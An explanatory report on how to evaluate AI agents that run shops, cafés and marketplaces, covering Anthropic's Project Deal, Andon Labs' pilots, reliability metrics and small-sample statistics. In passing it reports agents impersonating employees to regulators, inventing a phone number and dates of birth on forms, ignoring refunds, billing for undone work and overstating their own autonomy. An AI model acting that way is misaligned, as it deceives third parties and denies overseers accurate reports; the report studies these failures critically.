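Bottleneck Labs changed the model, the prompt and the business between its two trials. Anthropic ran a much more tightly controlled experiment, described in *Project Deal* (2026). In a one-week marketplace in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's San Francisco employees. The goods were physical, but the agents' job ended when they agreed on a price.

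Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The agents posted items and haggled on Slack, and closed deals without asking the employees. Anthropic does not recommend using agents this way in the real world.

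Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know how the runs differed or which one would count. Anthropic waited until after a survey to reveal that the real run was one of the two all-Opus runs. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

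The table compares the two models. A difference counts as clear if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Chance that an item sells | 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
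| Owner's satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.2 points higher | No |

The price differences are meaningful given that the median item cost $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike for the same owner to the same buyer for $38. These estimates cover only completed deals, so they could overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding promising buyers and sellers.

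The people whom Haiku represented mostly did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of its deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, compared with 4.05 for Opus. Anthropic also showed employees their results from all four runs and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. With so few people, this split could easily be due to chance, but there could also be a real preference for Opus.

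People might not notice a worse deal, since a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike has no reason to think another agent could have got $65. They may also have cared more about which things they ended up with than about a few dollars. No goods changed hands in the mixed runs, so nobody lost money by having Haiku as their agent. People might check more carefully if larger sums were at stake.

Asking an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers told to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices their owners had set. The agents did follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request. Saul's instructions seem to have mattered more, which isn't surprising because they changed what counted as success, while an instruction to bargain hard changes an agent's manner.

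Some deals show how little information the agents had about their owners. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its owner already had. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home.

A stronger model may not have the same advantage in every market. *Project Deal* mostly involved two agents bargaining over one item. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) contrasts this setup with Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a study in which agents chose among many merchants. When the number of merchants rose from 3 to 100, buyers' results fell by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 but by 4.3 percent with the older GPT-4o. The article also notes that Anthropic sells the stronger model and benefits from evidence that it is worth paying for.

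### What each design can reveal

Skyfall's businesses had customers and accounts before Steve arrived, so Skyfall can compare revenue before and after each purchase. This shows whether a business improved, but not whether the AI was the reason. A new owner usually brings money and attention, and a human buyer might also have doubled the revenue of a neglected product. Skyfall intends to spend $2 million on five more start-ups. If it bought more than five and gave a random half to human managers, it could separate Steve's contribution from the effect of new ownership.

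GutCheck was also running before the pilot, but one day is too short to compare with its earlier history, so five new users might be a good result or an ordinary one. The log is more informative than the result because it shows what Saul did when its first plans failed. One run shows that an agent with this model and mandate can try to buy users, but not how often it would.

*Project Deal* provides the firmest evidence because Anthropic assigned models to people at random and kept the people, their goods and their instructions the same. But all four runs used agents, so they showed that Opus bargains better than Haiku, not whether either bargains better than the employees. A fifth run in which the employees haggled for themselves would have provided that baseline.

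## Deciding what counts as success

On 12 May 2026, Landymore wrote in a headline that Gemini was "Inexorably Driving" the Stockholm café "Out of Business". The article compared the café's sales in its first few weeks with what it had spent. Three days later, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the same early weeks but put the sales in the headline.

People who ask whether a pilot worked may have any of five measures in mind.

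| Measure | What it tells an owner | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Whether the business took in more than it paid out | R − C |
| Full-cost profit | Whether it would still be ahead after paying for everything it used | F = R − (G + L + W + A + H + S) |
| Gain over baseline | Whether the AI did better than the alternative | F(AI) − F(baseline) |
| Reliability | Whether the AI behaves dependably | Four scores between 0 and 1 |
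| Worst event | How bad the most serious incident was | The largest of s₁, s₂, … sₙ |

R is revenue and C is the costs the business itself paid. Full-cost profit, F, is revenue minus the cost of goods sold (G), rent (L), wages (W), AI usage fees (A), supervisors' time (H) and a share of the set-up costs (S). For example, if a shop spent $18,000 on fittings for a three-year lease, S would be $500 a month. Each s is the severity of one incident.

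### Andon Market's accounts

Luna's shop opened on 10 April with $100,000 in the bank and a rent of $7,500 a month, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). After about four months, the shop had sold 800 items for about $25,000, AI usage had cost about $26,000, and just under $62,000 remained, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, which draws on a report in *Der Spiegel*.

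If the $25,000 from sales went into the same account, the $38,000 fall is too small to account for all the shop's costs. The shop would have paid out about $63,000. Four months' rent and the AI fees come to $56,000, which leaves $7,000 for stock, wages and fittings. But the goods it sold cost between $15,000 and $18,000, based on the margins of about 28 to 40 percent that Luna gave in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*.

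The published balance therefore can't include all the shop's costs. An earlier spending figure also seems too low to cover them. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put Luna's spending at about $13,000 when the shop was roughly three weeks old. A month's rent and three weeks of AI fees would have used up about $12,000, leaving about $1,000 for wages and everything else. Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, so it may be paying the rent, the wages or both from its own money.

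The next table estimates the full-cost profit, excluding set-up costs. It assumes that two employees each worked 40 hours a week for 17 weeks at $25 an hour, and that someone at Andon Labs spent five hours a week on the shop at $60 an hour.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $25,000 | Reported |
| Goods sold | −$15,000 to −$18,000 | Estimated from Luna's margins |
| AI usage | −$26,000 | Reported |
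| Rent | −$30,000 | Four months at the reported rent |
| Wages | −$34,000 | Assumed hours and pay |
| Supervision | −$5,100 | Assumed hours and pay |
| Full-cost profit | About −$85,000 to −$88,000 | |

The loss is more than twice the fall in the balance. The wage and supervision figures are guesses, but the shop lost at least $46,000 without them. If the balance excludes rent and wages, paying them would have used up the remaining $62,000. If it excludes AI fees and wages instead, about $2,000 would be left. Some of the money went into stock that is still unsold, but that stock may not be worth what Luna paid, since The Star reports that Luna could not stop ordering candles.

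Rent, wages and AI fees together cost about $22,500 a month. To cover them at a 40 percent margin, the shop would need monthly sales of $56,250, nine times what it achieved. Even if the AI were free, it would still need $40,000. Andon Labs chose the expensive street, so it would be unfair to blame Luna for the whole loss.

It is fairer to judge Luna on what it controlled. Schäfer reports that Luna priced Richard Rhodes' *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* at $48, although the label underneath gave the regular price as $25. It also told the staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to phone it to ask what anything cost. The staff eventually ignored the instruction and put prices on the goods. The shop sold about seven items a day, and these decisions probably hurt sales.

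### Andon Café's accounts

The café's early losses are easier to excuse. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that, as of May, it had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000, so it must have paid out at least $21,700. Much of this went on one-time set-up costs, and Andon Labs hoped the finances would level out.

A $13,000 deposit may account for most of the spending. PYMNTS reports that Mona's first list of tasks included a deadline for it. If the café paid the deposit from its budget and can get it back at the end of the lease, it reduced the balance without being a loss. Paying it would have left only about $8,700 for equipment, stock and everything else. Napkins and rubber gloves could hardly have cost $16,000, though Landymore blames needless supplies for using up more than three quarters of the budget.

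The early revenue also made the café look more successful than it was. The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in its first 14 days. During that time, one customer paid $952 for 300 codes for free coffee, which the café still had to make, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

By November, set-up costs could no longer explain the losses. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's AI fees matched or exceeded the revenue, leaving nothing to cover rent, wages and ingredients. Ten purchases averaging $8 would bring in $80, probably less than the cost of one barista for the day.

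These running losses will continue until sales rise or costs fall. The café had less than $5,000 in May and was still open six months later, so Andon Labs has presumably added money or pays some of the bills itself. Supervision adds a little to the costs. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) mentions an Andon Labs employee who lives nearby and looks after the till and the technology, though she rarely comes in.

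### Compared with what?

A shop's profit or loss doesn't by itself show whether an AI is a good manager. A new shop pays for rent, shelves and stock before it has regular customers, and many human owners lose money in their first year. A busy street can also make up for a lot of bad decisions. Suppose an AI's shop lost $80,000 and an identical shop with a human manager lost $95,000. The AI would have done $15,000 better, even though both shops were failing.

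Andon Market had no identical human-run shop to compare it with. The closest thing to a baseline is a remark from an employee quoted by Schäfer. Luna had still not obtained the permit for the awning and shop sign, and the employee said a human would have dealt with it long ago. At Anthropic's office shop, loss-making weeks became rare, which shows progress. Without figures for a human shopkeeper, though, it doesn't show the parity with humans that Lukas Petersson described to Fortune.

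The experiments also change how customers behave. Luna acknowledged in its post for Andon Market that some people come because they are curious about AI, which probably raises sales. Sources reports that customers have to call Luna to pay because Andon Labs wants them to experience it, though there is no technical reason for the call. This probably lowers sales. In Stockholm, the novelty may have worn off. *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026), from the coffee trade site Qahwa World, estimated 50 to 80 customers a day at first, compared with fewer than ten purchases on most days in November.

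The choice of baseline can change whether a pilot counts as a success, as it did in AutoVend, where most of the profitable agents did worse than a simple stock-control program. Andon Market could be compared with a human manager, with software that reorders whatever sells, or with the two employees running the shop without a manager. The last option may be the hardest to beat on cost.

A fair comparison with human managers would need several similar shops, randomly assigned to an AI or a human manager. Each manager should have the same budget, rent, staff, mandate and authority, and every shop should take payment the same way. The accounts should include the human managers' salaries as well as the AI's fees. The organisers should choose their measures before opening day and keep the shops open until the novelty has worn off. The staff would know who their manager was, but customers would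 not need to. If each shop lost about $85,000 over four months, ten pairs of shops like Andon Market would lose around $1.7 million, which may explain why nobody has done this.

Andon Labs could test a single task with much less work, in a few minutes a day. Every evening, a barista could write down how much bread they would order before seeing Mona's order, and the company could then compare both figures with the next day's sales. The comparison would not work well on days when the bread ran out, because nobody would know how many more sandwiches the café could have sold.

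### The four parts of reliability

Profit is a total, so a few good weeks can hide erratic decisions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to measure whether an agent is dependable. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and use twelve measures to cover the four.

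**Consistency** means getting the same result when nothing has changed. The researchers run a task several times and calculate the share of successes, p. The score for that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Three other measures compare runs by the types of action the agent took, the order of those actions, and the time and money used.

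The replays of Luna's dismissal case give an example, with p as the share of runs in which a model recommended dismissal. GPT-4o did so in 20 percent of its runs, which gives a consistency of 0.36. Four newer models always recommended dismissal and GPT-5.6 Terra never did, so all five score 1. An owner would want to know whether a model's answer is right as well as whether it is consistent.

**Robustness** is how well performance holds up when conditions change:

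robustness = success rate under disturbance ÷ normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1

Rabanser and colleagues test robustness by making tools fail, changing the format of data and rewording instructions. Their tests disrupt an agent's tools, not the agent itself, but the ratio can also be applied to a whole shop. If every sale at Andon Market failed on the day Luna was offline, as the sale of the two mugs did, the shop's robustness to that outage was zero.

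**Predictability** is whether an agent knows when it is likely to fail. The agent states its confidence, c, as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, y, is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

One measure is based on the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, adjusted so that 1 is a perfect score. Two others check whether an agent that is 80 percent confident succeeds about 80 percent of the time, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Less than two weeks after the shop opened, KTVU reported Luna's forecast that it could turn a profit in three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. If Luna had been 90 percent confident, the forecast would have scored 0.19. At 20 percent, it would have scored 0.96. One forecast can't show that an agent is badly calibrated, but Luna could forecast sales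 every week, which would produce enough forecasts to judge its calibration within a few months.

**Safety**, in the narrow sense used here, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm follows:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. If there were two such emails among 1,000 tasks and both counted as serious, Mona's safety score would still be 0.998. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three parts, and treat it as a separate, hard limit.

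### Has reliability kept pace with ability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks.

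Newer models broke fewer rules and judged their own chances of success better on average, but they still often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching the same problem. Most models coped well with broken tools but were more easily thrown off by a reworded instruction. The most common violation in customer service was an incorrect charge or refund, which is worrying for anyone who plans to let an agent handle payments.

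These results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the ones leading the business simulations now. The gap between accuracy and consistency is also limited, because an agent that solved every task would be perfectly consistent. The tests exclude deliberate attacks, so an agent could score well and still give away its stock to a journalist who shows it forged board minutes.

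Few pilots publish the data needed to calculate such scores. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They also point out that a list of incidents gives no failure rate without a count of how often the system could have failed. For example, PYMNTS reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times in the café's early weeks. Missing five deadlines out of six would be terrible, while missing five out of 50 might be tolerable. By contrast, we can calculate a rate for Luna's employee, who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, or about 74%.

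### The worst event

The worst event can matter more than any average. One of Mona's missed deadlines led to an emergency delivery at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on a day off for it. Mona also wasted $106 on delivery fees by placing ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. These mistakes were annoying and fairly cheap. The emails to regulators cost almost nothing, but they put false statements on record in the names of people who had not written them.

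An organiser should decide how to rank incidents by severity before the pilot starts, because it is tempting to call an incident minor once it has happened. The length of the trial also matters. A café open for seven months has more chances to go badly wrong than an app that runs for one day, so a single day without incidents is weak evidence of safety.

### As good as a human, or no serious failures?

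Anthropic's standard for the office shop was that the AI should do about as well as a human for less money. This is a sensible test for decisions whose mistakes are small, reversible and borne by the owner. Human shopkeepers also order too many or too few napkins. If an AI wasted $200 a month more than a human but cost $1,000 a month less, the owner would be better off.

Luna may not meet even the second half of this standard. Its AI fees come to about $78,000 a year at the reported rate, which might pay for a human manager at a small shop. Those fees could fall, but Luna would still need some human supervision.

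Good results elsewhere don't make up for some mistakes. A month of well-chosen stock doesn't offset a wrongly labelled sandwich that gives a customer an allergic reaction, or a false statement with an employee's name on it. For mistakes like these, an owner needs a limit on serious failures, which an agent must meet before anyone looks at its profit. The limit can't be zero, because no human manager would meet that either. Rabanser and colleagues note that even American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

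The right standard also depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It could be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable working alone. So the same agent might draft the café's orders and its letters to the city, with a barista approving only the letters.

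An owner who applied only Anthropic's standard could reward misconduct. An agent that ignores refund requests, as Claude Opus 5 did in simulation, looks more profitable than an honest manager, at least until customers complain elsewhere.

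## Counting the human help

When a pilot makes a profit, some of the credit may belong to the people who stopped the agent's worst decisions. The accounts won't show this, because they don't record losses that someone prevented. An agent running one of Andon Labs' office machines agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each, and would have bought them to resell if a person hadn't had to approve the purchase. If it had bought ten at $1,000 each, the business would have lost $9,950.

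Human help can also turn a failure into a success. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. On their own, both agents produced solutions that only appeared to work, but Claude Code succeeded when a human guided it. A report that mentioned only the success would mislead anyone who planned to run the agent without guidance.

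According to Fortune, Lukas Petersson says Andon Labs' shops and cafés have no human "decision-makers". Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* goes further, describing the founders as free to sit back and observe. Whether this is accurate depends on which kinds of human help are counted.

### Six kinds of help

Physical labour counts least against a claim of autonomy. Landymore reports that humans did the catering at Andon Café while Mona sent them instructions on Slack, but a human manager might also leave the cooking to others. Employees' help counts more when they make the manager's decisions. In the account that Willison quotes, the baristas had to tell Mona that they couldn't cook the eggs it had ordered. They were correcting a purchase, even though they wouldn't be listed as supervisors.

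A human has to perform legal acts such as signing a lease, so a human signature doesn't show that the agent is incompetent. But choosing what to sign is a management decision, and Andon Labs' founders signed the shop's lease before they gave Luna its instructions, so Luna chose neither the location nor the rent. At the reported rent, the lease commits the company to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times the $100,000 that Luna received.

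How much an approval gate matters depends on how often the person refuses. If an owner approves 200 orders in a row without changing any, the agent could probably have placed them alone, but if the owner refuses 20 of them, the two are running the shop together. Outsiders could learn more from the purchase check in Project Vend if they knew how many orders it had stopped.

A prompt that points the agent to a problem is substantial help, even if it is only one sentence long, because noticing problems is much of a manager's job. Luna recommended dismissing its employee only after someone at Andon Labs had raised the question. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans then reviewed and carried out the decision. A log entry that read only "AI dismissed an employee" would omit both kinds of help.

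In a rescue, a person undoes what the agent has done or takes over from it. Rescues count fully against a claim of autonomy. Bottleneck Labs had to void every invoice its agents sent for work they had not done. Anthropic's overseers had to take back control after Claudius announced that an employee had become chief executive.

Repairs to the scaffold are harder to classify. When its checkout tool broke, Luna reported the fault, much as a human shopkeeper would call an electrician. But if an organiser adds a rule because the agent keeps making the same mistake, the organiser has solved the problem, and the trial is now testing a different system.

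Replacing the model changes the system even more. According to earlier reports, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows an iPad listing Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2, so Andon Labs has replaced the model at least once. If the shop is better run now, the new model may be the reason. The name "Luna" stayed the same when the model changed, so a record of the pilot should include the date of each new model and set of instructions.

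### The App Store experiment

An experiment that Kapoor and colleagues published in May 2026 is a good example of how to account for human help. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the OpenClaw scaffold and had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers kept the app simple because they mainly wanted to test how the agent handled the paperwork, which included security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms.

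The researchers defined success in advance as publication of the app. They also decided to count interventions, separating unavoidable ones from those that reflected a limitation of the agent. They found faults in the setup through two dry runs, which stopped before submission to spare Apple's reviewers. They told the agent that this was a test and that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

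The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. Humans intervened five times. Four of these were unavoidable, either because Apple requires a person for steps such as confirming a two-factor login, or because OpenClaw crashed and needed a restart. The researchers acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure instead of the agent was a judgement call.

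The avoidable intervention came when the agent couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent then searched its files, found a key that gave it access another way, and went back to checking on the review. The researchers consider this a memory lapse rather than a lack of ability. That distinction matters less to a business owner, who needs the agent to remember things without help. Luna, too, could apply its lateness policy once somebody reminded it to look.

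The run cost about $1,000 in model fees. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The checking cost this much partly because the researchers set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, without prompting, the agent passed the checks to subagents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

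The setup also took about eight hours of human work and another $50 in model fees. At $60 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for supervision at Andon Market, the human work would cost $480. That is about 19 times what the agent's work on the app cost, although anyone who published more apps could reuse the setup.

The count of interventions did not include the agent's most troubling act. Apple's review form asked for a phone number, and the agent invented one instead of asking the researchers. They discovered this only when they read the logs. They think their instructions may have encouraged it, since they had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help.

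Something similar happened in Make Me a Million-Bench, where GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help even though the rules allowed none. By Faisal's account, Gemini 4 Neon relied on people less than the other two models did and handled jobs itself that they handed off. But it twice gave a false date of birth when signing up for a service, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do, calling it "a false statement about identity". If Andon Labs had ranked the models by independence alone, Gemini 4 Neon would have come first despite the false dates.

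### Six recommendations for reporting

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations, based on this experiment and a survey of earlier ones:

1. State what ability the trial measures and what a success would show.
2. Let people help with obstacles unrelated to that ability, but record when, why and how they do so.
3. Read the agent's logs closely, and publish them so that other researchers can check the analysis.
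4. Monitor the agent while it works, for example with a second agent that flags anything unusual.
5. Do dry runs to find faults in the scaffold and the rules of the test.
6. Report what the trial cost as well as what the agent achieved.

A monitoring agent might have flagged the invented phone number before the form reached Apple. Publishing the logs lets outsiders check what happened in an experiment, even though they can't repeat it because the websites and people involved will have changed. Kapoor and colleagues published their logs in full.

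They found that almost every published trial of this kind lacked at least one of the following: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside ability. Yet their survey table describes the human role in Project Vend only as "Monitoring", when people at Andon Labs and Anthropic also stocked the shelves, acted as the wholesalers, checked purchases and took back control after the confused election.

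### Who did what

A fuller record would name the people behind each part of the business, as the table does for the main pilots. For example, PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs signed the Stockholm café's lease and then handed it to Mona. In the table, "presumably" marks an inference.

| Pilot | Who signs contracts? | Who employs staff? | Who approves purchases? | Who does physical work? | Who steps in? |
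|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, at Anthropic | Humans | Andon Labs | A person | Andon Labs' staff | Andon Labs and Anthropic |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs' founders signed the lease | Andon Labs | Luna, for routine orders | Shop staff | Andon Labs |
| Andon Café | Andon Labs signed the lease | Presumably Andon Labs | Mona, for routine orders | Baristas | Baristas and an Andon Labs employee |
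| Bottleneck Labs' trials | Presumably Bottleneck Labs | No staff | The agent, within its budget | Nobody | Bottleneck Labs |
| Skyfall AI's businesses | Humans | Presumably Skyfall AI, if anyone | A human owner for the most important ones, Steve for the rest | Nobody | The owner |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Unclear, since Astra refused to accept terms of service | No staff | The agent, within its budget | Nobody | Nobody under the rules, though Astra asked for help |

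The pilots differ most in who approves purchases, which makes their results hard to compare. In Project Vend, a person could stop a bad order before it cost anything. Luna and Mona could place most orders themselves, so their businesses received and paid for the mistaken ones. This may partly explain why the office shop later looked better run than the boutique or the café.

### Luna's account and a worker's

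Accounts of Andon Market differ even on basic facts. Luna said it had signed the lease, but the founders signed it. The shop's website calls it "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and gives Luna's title as "Owner", but Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs fully owned the shop.

In its post for Andon Market, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day and that "most happen without human input". But one of the shop's workers told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store. Both descriptions could be fair, because Luna may well order the stock and write the rota without help while the worker decides most of what happens when the shop is open. The staff also overruled Luna at least once, by putting prices on the goods against its instructions.

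Counting decisions wouldn't show how much humans helped, because an order for greeting cards and a three-year lease would each count as one. Luna's post argues that what matters is whether Luna "own[s] the outcomes", and says that it does. That is a different question from who made the decisions, and the answer is also doubtful, because Luna won't owe the rent if the shop fails.

A forum user publicly asked Andon Market for logs, which could show what share of the work humans did. Luna instead gave a few examples of its own choosing, which aren't enough to work out that share.

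### Simple measures

Organisers could give a much better answer without publishing every message. Whenever a person intervened, someone could record the date, the kind of help, who had noticed the problem, and what the agent would otherwise have done. This would take a minute or two each time.

The simplest measure is the number of interventions per week, broken down by kind. The App Store experiment had five interventions in ten days, or 3.5 a week, of which 0.7 were avoidable. If Astra's 21 requests covered all five of its businesses, it asked for help about nine times per business per week. An owner could use these rates to track one agent over time, but they don't show which agent was better, because the tasks and rules were different.

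A low rate of human intervention may only mean that nobody was watching. For months, nobody acted on the lateness of Luna's employee, and a weekly count of interventions would have made those months look like successful independence. Organisers should also record how many problems the agent noticed before a human did, and how many hours people spent supervising it.

Another useful measure is the share of decisions that people reverse:

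reversal rate = decisions reversed ÷ decisions reviewed

Suppose an agent makes 280 decisions in a week, and a supervisor reviews 50 of them and reverses five. The reversal rate is 10 percent of reviewed decisions. Dividing by all 280 would give a rate below 2 percent, but only because nobody reviewed the other 230.

The supervisor should choose the 50 decisions at random. If they pick only those that look suspicious, the sample will probably have a higher rate of bad decisions than the week as a whole. With a random sample, a rate of 10 percent suggests that the agent made roughly 28 bad decisions that week and that about 23 of them went uncorrected. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate and could easily miss a rare but serious mistake, so a person should still check every large purchase and every message to a regulator.

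## How much a small pilot can show

Kapoor and colleagues needed only one published app to show that an agent could get through Apple's review. Similarly, one failure was enough to show that an agent with a payment account can bill strangers for work it has not done, as Qwen 3.8 did. But an owner also wants to know how often to expect each outcome, and one event is weak evidence of that. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 30 days, its true rate could be anything from one mistake in about 600 days to one in seven, allowing a one-in-20 chance of error at each end.

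Kapoor and colleagues accept this limit because they are looking for the best an agent can do, and one good run can show that. If an agent rarely succeeds, they point out, a single success shows that the task is feasible but not what to expect from a typical attempt. Where possible, they would also report the success rate per dollar spent, or the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k. If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, then

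pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Counting an agent as successful if any of several attempts succeeds suits a programmer who can run it ten times and keep the best result. A shop owner has only one chance to get each month's work right. Pan and colleagues recommend all-of-k reporting, which measures how often all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pᵏ.

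| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 97 percent | 0.0006 percent |
| 90 percent | Nearly 100 percent | 35 percent |
| 99 percent | Nearly 100 percent | 90 percent |

If each attempt is a day in a shop, an agent with a 90 percent chance of a good day would have at least one bad day in about two thirds of ten-day periods.

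Small trials are also poor at ranking models. Kapoor and colleagues warn that two runs of the same model can differ more than two different models do. Make Me a Million-Bench compared three models with five businesses each, so their order could easily change in a second round.

A small pilot is better at showing why something went wrong. The lateness policy dropped out of Luna's context window, and the same thing could happen in any shop run by an AI with a similar scaffold. One case was enough to find the problem and suggest a repair. But the logs of a long trial can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues caution that no way of reading them is certain to catch everything important.

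### The rule of three

An agent that runs a shop for 30 days without a serious failure could still have a failure rate above zero. Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has gone well for every patient so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains a rule for such cases that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients had a complication, we can be 95 percent confident that the true complication rate is at most about 3/n.

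To derive the rule, let p be the chance of a failure on any one day, and assume that the days are independent. The chance of n quiet days in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. As Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, the upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

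When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A single quiet day rules out only daily failure rates above 95 percent. For 30 quiet days, the rule gives an upper limit of 10 percent a day on the failure rate, and the exact equation gives 9.5 percent. An agent that failed every ten or eleven days on average would still have a one in 20 chance of going 30 days without a failure. The shop would need about 3,000 quiet days, or more than eight years, to bring the limit down to one failure in 1,000 days.

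Counting decisions instead of days doesn't lower the upper limit on the daily risk of failure. If the agent places 40 orders a day, a month without failures contains 1,200 orders, and the limit falls to 0.25 percent per order. But at 40 orders a day, that still allows a daily risk of about 10 percent.

The true rate may be far below the limit, so the limit isn't a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious limits can lead people to make bad decisions. Suppose an agent has had 30 days without an incident and a human manager has had 300. Their limits are about 10 percent and 1 percent, and an owner who compared the two would choose the human only because the human had been there longer.

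Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what is already known. If similar shops had three serious failures in 100 days, adding 30 days without one makes three in 130, or about 2.3 percent a day. If we start from no information, the estimate depends on how we represent ignorance. Two standard ways give expected rates of 3.1 percent and 1.6 percent for the same 30 days. For AI pilots, it is hard to decide which earlier shops are similar enough, since most of them used a different model or scaffold.

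Adding up the limits for several kinds of failure also exaggerates the risk, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as compounded pessimism. Suppose an owner worries about five kinds of failure, and none occurs in 30 days. The limit for each kind is 10 percent a day, so the five limits add up to 50 percent. But since none of the five occurred, the limit on their combined rate is also about 10 percent a day.

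### The calculation for driverless cars

Two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They then asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate was no higher. The number of miles is

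n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

where C is the required confidence and F is the failure rate per mile. For 95 percent confidence, the answer is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. In Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions.

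Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting a limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Estimating the rate of other rare events this precisely also takes about 96 observations, so a shop that had one serious failure a month would need eight years.

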